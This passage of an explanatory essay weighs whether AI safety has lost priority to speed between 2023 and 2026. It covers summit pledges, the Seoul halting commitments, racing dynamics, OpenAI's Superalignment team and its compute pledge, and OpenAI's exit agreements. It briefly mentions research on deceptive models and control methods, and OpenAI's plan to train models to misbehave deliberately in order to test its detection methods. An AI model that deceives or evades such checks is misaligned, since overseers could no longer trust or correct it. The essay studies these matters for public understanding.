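# Concerns that AI safety has lost priority to speed and innovation, and how civil society has responded

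## What the complaint says and how it can be tested

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes research on how models behave, the tests companies run before releasing a model, and the laws and public bodies that oversee both. In 2023 and early 2024, governments and the largest AI companies made public promises about AI safety. Since then, a growing number of campaign groups, researchers and company employees have complained that the same governments and companies now put speed, growth and competition first.

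The strongest version of the complaint starts in 2023, when governments and companies accepted that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, could do serious harm, and promised to look for the danger before release. The models have since become far more powerful, so the reasons for care are stronger. On this view, governments and companies have nevertheless loosened their promises because caution would lose them money and position, and the people who would suffer from a mistake have no part in the decision. In March 2026 a group of former heads of government, Nobel laureates and AI researchers made much of this argument in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). They rejected the usual excuses for inaction: that the technology moves too quickly to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical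 competition matters more than public safety. In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, Reddy (2026) gave the verdict of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank: "every major power chose innovation over safety."

Nobody can check a sentence that broad. It bundles together several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

### Four meanings of "deprioritised"

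A government can drop the word "safety" from its speeches while its testers keep working as before, and a company can hire more safety researchers but give them less time with each model. The table lists the claims separately, with a test for each.

| Claim | Baseline | Indicator | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official language changed | Summit declarations and strategies of 2023 and early 2024 | What the same governments ask for later, and who signs | Later texts that ask for as much testing and oversight, or more |
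| Rules were weakened | The text and start dates of each law as adopted | Duties cut, narrowed or postponed | New binding duties that outweigh the cuts |
| Money and staff moved | Safety's share of budgets, staff, computing power or papers before 2024 | The same share in later years | A share that holds or rises |
| Testing and release practice got worse | A company's written policy and its treatment of its previous model | Days of testing, date of the safety report, tests dropped | Equal or better testing of a more capable model |

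Language is the easiest of these to check and to change, and the result depends heavily on the starting date. The usual starting point is the AI Safety Summit that the UK held in November 2023. But Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, pointed out that ministers from 29 countries met in New Delhi only weeks later and issued a declaration with a noticeably more pro-innovation tone. Measuring from the UK summit alone therefore shows a steeper fall in the emphasis on safety than counting both meetings. Since then, the language has not moved in only one direction. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier AI.

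An adopted law provides a baseline for judging whether rules have weakened, which makes the dispute over the European Union's AI Act a fairly clear test. More than 133 organisations and experts had urged the European Commission not to reopen the law. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, the campaigners then objected that the Commission, the Council and the Parliament had all, to different extents, taken positions that cut its safeguards. When a bill fails, no existing rule becomes weaker, but a gap in the rules remains. Safeguards there depend largely on what each company decides, as the researcher Caio Machado argued in CIVICUS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026).

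The best available figures on resources go against the complaint, at least for research. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Most of the rise came during the years of alleged neglect, with the share growing from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* had estimated that safety made up 1–3% of AI publications, but the two counts cover different sets of papers, so the difference between them does not measure growth. Conference papers are also weak evidence about budgets or headcount inside companies. The growth was also uneven, with only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers dealing mainly with biological risk, dangerous-capability tests, deceptive models or methods for controlling them,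 the topics that campaigners on catastrophic risk talk about most.

The claim about practice is the hardest to measure because companies hold most of the records. Outsiders often rely on scorecards instead. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, gave no company better than a C+ in its mid-2026 index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But a single grade doesn't show whether a company's safety work has declined, which is what the complaint alleges. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI development, so it has a stake in the argument. Specific changes are better evidence, because outsiders can look up whether a company used to run a test and whether it still does. In an earlier round of the index, for example, the expert panel faulted Anthropic for ending its human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps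 people carry out a dangerous task (Euronews, 2025). OpenAI responded to criticism of its own practices by saying that safety is core to how it builds and deploys AI, a statement too general for outsiders to check in this way.

According to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, the panel behind the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that frontier systems are improving faster than the methods for regulating them and managing their risks. If so, safety work can grow every year and still fall behind, which complicates all of the tests. A company that points to its larger safety team and a critic who points to the wider gap may both be right, because one is measuring the amount of safety work and the other whether it is keeping up.

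### Who complains, and what they mean by safety

The groups that worry about catastrophe use "safety" to mean preventing mass death or a permanent loss of human control over AI. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, is also one of these groups.

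Rights groups such as Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, start from harms that have already happened: discrimination, surveillance and decisions that nobody can appeal. They see no reason to wait for more research. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, the signatories argued that the evidence of harm already justifies mandatory transparency and testing.

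Child-safety groups want companies to have to show that a system likely to affect children is safe and respects their rights before putting it on the market. This was the central demand of a 2026 campaign by more than 120 organisations and experts, led by the British charity 5Rights, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*. Labour groups worry about the loss or degradation of work, and campaigners on catastrophic risk have taken up that concern. In Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, spoke of a "race to replace" every human job.

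Practitioners, the people who build or evaluate AI systems, have made this complaint themselves. Their public letter of July 2026 was one of several such calls from researchers in a short time (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

For years the catastrophe and rights camps distrusted each other more than this list suggests. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the grievances on both sides. Ethics researchers, who study present harms such as wrongful arrests, held that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Safety researchers replied that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Public remarks made the distrust worse. In 2023, Tegmark said that once humanity is extinct the other issues "cease to even matter".

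*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) finds that a disagreement about knowledge underlies the dispute over priorities. Safety researchers tend to judge a system by its inputs and outputs, which they can score. Ethics researchers tend to think that a system has no meaning apart from the institutions that use it, and that a score taken in isolation therefore misses the harm.

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the split. In 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between authors in the same category. That figure may overstate the hostility, since they also found that 51% of authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both fields.

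Some critics object to the term "AI safety". Deepak P. argued that it can mean little more than quality control (the software works as intended) or security (hackers cannot subvert it). Suppose an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons that correlate with her race. The software has no bug and nobody has attacked it. Unless the system is required to produce explanations, she may never learn why she was rejected, and its owner can go on calling it safe. Silva supports this criticism with the finding that 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety papers. Part of that gap exists because Silva's definitions classify most work on social bias as ethics.

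These critics also question whether 2023 is a sound baseline. Campaigners on catastrophic risk remember it as the year when governments finally listened. Deepak P. saw a "hype" led by governments and corporations, with little involvement from universities, that was already pushing less visible harms out of European lawmaking. On that view, some people's concerns were losing priority while "safety" was gaining it. The camps have since moved closer. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both prominent on catastrophic risk, signed the Elders' declaration alongside Kate Crawford and Alondra Nelson, who are known for work on AI's social effects. The declaration asks governments to broaden "AI safety" to cover social, political and economic impact.

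### The race argument

Most of these groups say that a developer that fears an accident would still hurry because it is in a race. An example with invented numbers shows the logic. Two developers, A and B, each choose either to be careful, testing fully and releasing late, or to be fast. Their customers are worth 10 in total. If both make the same choice, they get 5 each. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each fast developer also creates a risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, and that risk costs both A and B 2 each.

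| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Being fast earns A 6 instead of 5 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B is fast, so A does better by being fast in either case. B reasons the same way, and they earn 1 each when they could have earned 5 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

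A remedy has to outweigh that margin of 1. A binding rule with a fine of 2 that every offender pays lowers the 6 to 4 and the 1 to −1, which makes careful the better choice whatever the rival does. The expected fine depends on enforcement as well as size, so if inspectors catch only one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 5.

Liability makes developers pay for harm to outsiders, which the table omits because developers do not otherwise pay for it. Suppose each developer that chooses fast exposes the public to expected harm worth 3. If courts make the developer pay for all of it, the developer no longer gains by choosing fast. But if victims recover less than a third, both developers still choose fast.

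Verification doesn't change the numbers in the table, but it lets each developer promise to be careful for as long as it can see that the other is. If the developers face the same choice repeatedly, and each goes fast for good once it catches the other cheating, a cheat gains 1 per round until discovery and loses 4 in every later round. If discovery takes one round, cheating tempts only a developer that values the next round at less than 20% of the present one. If discovery takes two rounds, the threshold rises to about 45%. Slow inspection therefore weakens the promise. So does a belief that the first to arrive wins for good, because a developer that believes this hardly values later rounds at all.

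The model leaves out that there are more than two developers, that some operate beyond the reach of any one country's law, and that governments race too. Reddy describes a loop in which each state's insecurity leads it to fund its own industry and avoid binding commitments, which makes its rivals more insecure. Critics call the hope of gaining an edge by dropping safety rules "regulation sacrifice". Perhaps most important, the dilemma depends on what developers believe about accidents. If the accident cost rises from 2 to anything above 3, both developers choose to be careful without any rule. If it is zero, they get 5 each whether or not they race, so neither has reason to regret racing. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a company's haste whether it is trapped in the race or thinks the danger is small.

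In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate AI risks, including competitive pressure. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm for 2025 to 2030.

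Competitive dynamics, defined in the study as racing that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with the two other highest-rated risks of the 24. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, if organisations carried on as they were. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, their estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. They judged users and the public to be the most exposed, and thought general-purpose developers and governments bore most of the responsibility. Saeri and colleagues read this as a collective-action problem like the one in the table, in which the developer that slows down bears the burden and everyone shares the benefit.

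The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Only 68 participants claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and people who specialise in a risk may well rate it highly. The researchers concede that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than experienced forecasters do, and they left "pragmatic" vague enough that each participant could imagine a different set of policies. When all the experts picked their top three concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most often chosen. One panellist thought it would be fairly easy to make the race less intense, because developers could found a mutual insurance company and police each other through it. The study supports the claim that racing is dangerous, but it did not measure whether anyone had cut back on safety.

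### The case against the complaint

Less emphasis on safety may be a correction to an earlier overreaction. The 2023 letter set GPT-4 as the stopping point, but developers have since released many far stronger models without the disaster its signatories feared. If officials overreacted that year, their return to talking about growth shows better judgement, and the 2023 promises are a poor standard to judge by.

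Delay also harms people, in ways that safety reports don't record. The Elders' signatories themselves expect great benefits in healthcare, education and agriculture, and delaying useful systems would delay those benefits. It may also delay safety research. SiliconANGLE, for example, describes an agent that Anthropic built from its Claude model to study how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. The payoff table leaves out these losses because it counts only what the developers gain. If each fast developer brought the public benefits worth more than the expected harm of 3, an agreement to be careful would help the two companies and leave everyone else worse off, as a cartel does.

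If this is a correction, though, oversight should tighten again as evidence of danger grows. To some extent it has. Reddy notes that governments began to weigh oversight before release after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and the call from 21 countries came later the same year. But this sequence would also be expected if Reddy is right about neglect, since oversight would then arrive late, only after the danger had become visible. The developers' own statements are harder to explain as part of a correction. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, and that other major developers backed him.

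## 2023 to mid-2024: the safety promises that became the yardstick

Amodei asked for a slowdown in September 2026, as the Future of Life Institute had in March 2023. In the fourteen months after the institute's request, governments and companies made most of the promises that critics now accuse them of breaking. Nearly all of those promises were voluntary, and several required less than people remember.

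### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) proposed that laboratories use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. By the time Fortune (2023) covered the letter a week later, it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies.

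The pause never happened. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. Their paper, *Why They're Worried*, draws on 37 replies and conversations with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

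Some signatories wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. Others wanted to reach the developers, and thought a public letter would make it easier for a cautious company to justify pausing. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, doubted that companies would pause, partly because of a prisoner's dilemma in which none could trust the others to do the same.

The sample is small and skewed. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to nearly every early signatory from MIT, and people with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. They also heard from nobody who had refused to sign. But if the replies are roughly typical, the lack of a pause is a poor measure of whether the letter failed. Regulation is a better measure, since none of the respondents thought the free market could be fully trusted with AI.

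In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the second letter, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement did not commit the signatories to any action, but it put the three chief executives on record as acknowledging the danger.

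### The White House commitments and Biden's order

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

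The full text of the promises is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Companies promised "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The testers would check whether the model helps people make biological or chemical weapons, finds software flaws, copies itself or discriminates. For each significant new release, the companies would publish a report with the model's safety test results and main limitations. They would also protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model, and give access only to staff who needed them.

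The other five commitments were looser. Companies promised to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, reward outsiders who found flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, prioritise research on bias and privacy, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change. The text covers both discrimination and bioweapons, so rights groups and campaigners on catastrophic risk can both cite it.

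The commitments that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful" than any on the market in July 2023, so GPT-4 was exempt. Nobody defined that phrase, and the companies agreed no deadline for their reports. The missing deadline matters for later complaints about late reports, because a company that publishes a month after launch has arguably kept the letter of its promise.

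The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that new laws would be necessary.

The Biden administration kept part of its promise on 30 October 2023, when the president signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The order told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on their training, who held the weights and the results of red-team tests. Companies that owned very large computing clusters had to report those as well. Unlike the July commitments, these requirements were mandatory, but they covered only disclosure, so a company whose model did badly in a test had to tell the government but could still release the model.

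The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) also dealt with harms unrelated to extinction. Its opening passage lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation and the displacement of workers. The order was vulnerable because a president can revoke a predecessor's order without Congress's approval. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

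On the day Biden signed, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies agreed eleven guiding principles for AI and a code of conduct for developers, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). Under the code, developers should assess risks, be transparent and put security controls in place. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes the code as "voluntary guidance". Apart from the backing of more governments, the code adds little to the White House commitments.

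### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

Two days later the UK opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and said the developers of those models had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Critics quote this language when they say governments have since changed their position. They tend to leave out another passage, in which the same governments agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

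The testing plan came from a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but not China. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported the plan as an agreement among 27 governments, which conflates the two documents.

In the published statement, the participants acknowledged that developers and governments should assess new models rigorously "before and after they are deployed". The statement did not oblige any company to hand over a model, and Axios noted at the time that nobody had settled which models the testing would cover, or when. A week later, ministers described a firmer agreement in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), reporting that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models and had committed to allow tests before release.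 The companies may well have said so at the summit. Even so, a company that later released a model without letting the government test it would have broken the promise ministers reported, but probably not the one in the statement.

Somebody had to do the testing, so the UK used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, then four months old, and its mission was to "minimise surprise" from sudden advances in AI, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Its first task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. The United States announced an AI Safety Institute of its own, which would put into practice the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body. (Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025.)

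Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued that companies should not "mark their own homework", but he also said he would not rush to regulate them. In a speech quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, he asked how ministers could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and pointed to the £100 million his government had put into the taskforce. Building expertise before writing law is reasonable, but it meant that the institute would need the cooperation of the companies it was supposed to check.

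### What the critics wanted, and who was in the room

Before the summit began, more than 100 organisations called it "a missed opportunity" and a "closed door event" in an open letter to Sunak. They said it was too concerned with speculation about remote risks from systems built by the same corporations that wanted to shape the rules. The TUC, the British trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included union federations from Europe and the United States, Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla, according to Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

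They gave ordinary examples: an algorithm that fires a worker, a lender that profiles an applicant by postcode, and police who rely on discredited predictions of crime. Damini Satija of Amnesty pointed out in Amnesty International UK's *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of technology* that only a week earlier Sunak had promoted AI as a way to catch benefit fraudsters, without mentioning research on how such systems discriminate.

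Some critics took part in the summit themselves. On its opening day, a dozen civil society participants, both organisations and individuals, issued their own statement, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wanted governments first to enforce the laws that already applied to AI, and then to pass new ones that would require independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, establish legal liability, give people a way to get redress, and empower regulators to impose sanctions. They argued that voluntary measures had a poor record, and that cars, aircraft and medicines showed that safety rules and innovation go together.

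They argued that a government without the institutions to deal with a biased benefits system will not have them ready for worse dangers in the future, which they did not dismiss. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so the statement had support from more than one camp. The signatories used the image of companies marking their own homework to argue that government should pass laws, while Sunak used it to argue that government should build a testing institute.

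The complaint about exclusion is partly right. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 46 entries under academia and civil society, against 40 for industry, but most of the 46 are universities and research institutes. One is the research arm of Cohere, an AI company, and another is the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which signed the Seoul commitments as a developer six months later. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety attended, but no trade union did, although the declaration lists employment among the areas of life that AI already affects.

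Half of the 40 industry places went to organisations based in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Matt Clifford, one of the summit's planners, had defended a guest list of about 100 people by saying that the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion (UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023)). Those reasons don't explain the choice of guests. Axios counted three representatives of civil society at the leaders' table. One of them, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, praised the promise of testing before release but also warned about entrenching the dominance of a few companies.

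The declaration gives the critics' concerns one paragraph, which recognises human rights, fairness, bias and privacy as issues that "need to be addressed", but the agenda at its end covers only frontier risks. Even if every company had kept all its voluntary promises, most of these organisations' complaint would have remained, because they had asked for laws.

### The Seoul promise

The most demanding promise came at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the matching safeguards were missing, as the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had advised before Bletchley. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, as well as Samsung, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu. Others had joined by February 2025.

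Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would name the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" and say how it would stay below them. Critics have since quoted the companies' commitment, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can "keep risks below the thresholds". The wording is from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held in a database of AI policy documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Bengio welcomed the promise to halt. ITPro was already expressing doubt that the companies would keep it in the headline of *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

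The sentence is strong, but almost every term in it depends on the company. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate". It may base them on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use it. The company runs the assessment and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. It must explain how outsiders take part "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. It may withhold commercially sensitive details, and it may change its approach later if it gives its reasons publicly.

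A hypothetical case shows how much room this leaves. A company sets its threshold at serious help for an amateur who wants to make a known pathogen, and its new model seems to give such help. The company could stop, add a filter and judge the remaining risk acceptable, decide that the test exaggerates what an amateur could do in a real laboratory, or raise the threshold and publish an explanation. The text allows all four, but it does rule out releasing a model that the company itself still judges to be over its threshold.

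A written threshold is useful because the company has to change it publicly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that all three company policies it examined included conditions for halting and could be updated. But the promise does little to prevent racing, because two companies can both keep it with very different thresholds, and the one with the laxer threshold releases first.

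Common risk thresholds would have closed much of that gap. Twenty-seven nations agreed at Seoul to develop them for frontier AI, including for models that could help people build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The nations agreed only to draw up proposals, which left each company to rely on its own thresholds in the meantime.

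Developers did better at publishing their safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by December 2025, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded those frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces how the idea spread from company policies to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and to statutes in California and New York. Both statutes require large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

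### Five promises to check

Much of what governments and companies said in these fourteen months is too vague to break. Five of the promises are specific enough for outsiders to check, at least in part:

- Testing: companies would put each major new model through internal and external red-teaming. Outsiders can look for named testers and dates, although no text sets a minimum number of days.
- Publication: companies would issue a report for every significant new model, and a safety framework before the summit in France. This is the easiest to check, because release dates are public.
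- Thresholds: each framework would say at what point a risk becomes intolerable. A reader can see whether the threshold is precise enough to test against, and whether the company has since moved it.
- Halting: a company would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Outsiders can rarely see a breach, but they can see a company rewrite the promise.
- Security: companies would restrict access to unreleased weights and watch for insider threats. Outsiders usually find out about a failure here only after a theft or a leak.

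## 2024: staff warnings at OpenAI and the veto of California's safety bill

In July 2023, the month of the White House commitments, OpenAI separately set up a research team called Superalignment and pledged a fifth of its computing power to the problem the team would work on. By May 2024, both team leaders had resigned and OpenAI had closed the team. Most complaints about speed and safety had come from outsiders, but now people who had done the safety work were making them too.

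### The 20% promise

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Developers relied heavily on human judgements of a model's behaviour, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* warned that this would fail once models became much smarter than their supervisors. The company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and run it at enormous scale. Other AI systems would help evaluate its work, and automated searches would look for problems in its behaviour and inner workings. OpenAI would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to check whether its tests caught them.

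OpenAI pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), citing six anonymous sources, reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for more capacity in between, but the sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

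It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording is vague. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It then owed the team 20 units by July 2027, but it could supply 5 a year, or 1 a year for three years and 17 in the last. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team which kind of schedule applied. On an even schedule, the team would have been due only about 4 units by the time it closed, so "nothing close to 20%" doesn't by itself prove a breach. The amount owed was also fixed, so if OpenAI later grew to 1,000 units, the 20 would be only 2% of the total.

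The refused requests are better evidence than the percentage, because they show that a company that had called the problem vital and set aside computing power for it refused to give more to the researchers working on it. Five of the sources said that access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. The sources thought he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its budget. Another source said the shortages had been there from the start. If that is right, OpenAI's practice never matched its announcement, which is a serious charge but a different one from saying that its priorities changed.

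### Leike's reasons and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024 and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build a safe and beneficial system. Leike, who resigned the same week, was much more critical. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote, in posts quoted by Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, and he said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work in the company.

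Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model". They also described a different approach, with more testing of models in development and less theory about making future ones safe. A commentary in Lawfare concluded that the best explanation for the closure was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

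Another possible explanation is that OpenAI folded the researchers into its wider research arm, as the company said. Holmes considered this in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who sit beside the people training a model may have more influence on it than a separate group does. But they also lose their own budget and a leader whose job is to defend it, which is a real disadvantage if Kahn's sources were right about how OpenAI allocated computing power.

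In July five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked OpenAI whether it would honour the 20% promise. OpenAI replied that it would, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). But Altman now described the promise as covering "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced by LatestLY (2024). In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI did say that it expected many teams to contribute, but to the alignment of superintelligence. It listed the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional work. If OpenAI counts the filtering of ChatGPT's answers towards the 20%, it has changed what it promised. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because they don't have the company's usage records.

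More people left during the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, estimated in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone by August. This is one critic's count of departures, and it gives little indication of how many people OpenAI hired to do similar work. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for human-level AI, left in October after running into problems over research he wanted to publish. OpenAI dissolved his team as well.

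Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, testified about the period in May 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission. She said the company had become less focused on research and more on products, and that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she could have stayed at OpenAI in another job but saw none that would let her do the work she cared about. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. Whatever the merits of his claims, her testimony is useful on staffing because it describes a second safety team closing within months of the first.

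### The price of criticism

For a few days after the May resignations, hardly anyone who had left would explain why. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that they were silent because OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

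Piper's second report, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, showed how OpenAI applied this pressure. In two cases the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee refused and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him it could prevent him from selling it. Shares in a private company are of little use to someone who may never be able to sell them, so this threat was nearly as serious as cancellation.

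Altman apologised. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision. Leaked documents made the second statement hard to believe, because some of the papers containing the clawback terms carried his signature, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Other papers bore the names of the chief strategy officer and the chief operating officer. (He may have signed without reading closely, but then he was careless about a document that controlled what his former staff could say.)

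Within a week of the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released people from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to criticise them. NBC Los Angeles (2024) quoted a spokesperson as saying the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees, so some remained bound. When the senators asked whether OpenAI would also give up its power to exclude critics from share sales, the company did not answer the question and repeated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

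*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a collection of statements from former staff, includes one from a person who signed the clause without being frightened by it. This person recalled assuming that OpenAI could not mean to sue over true and reasonable remarks, and had never considered that they might lose equity. Still, the agreements make the public record before May 2024 harder to interpret. Few former employees had complained openly, and outsiders could not know how many of the others were content and how many had signed.

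### The right to warn

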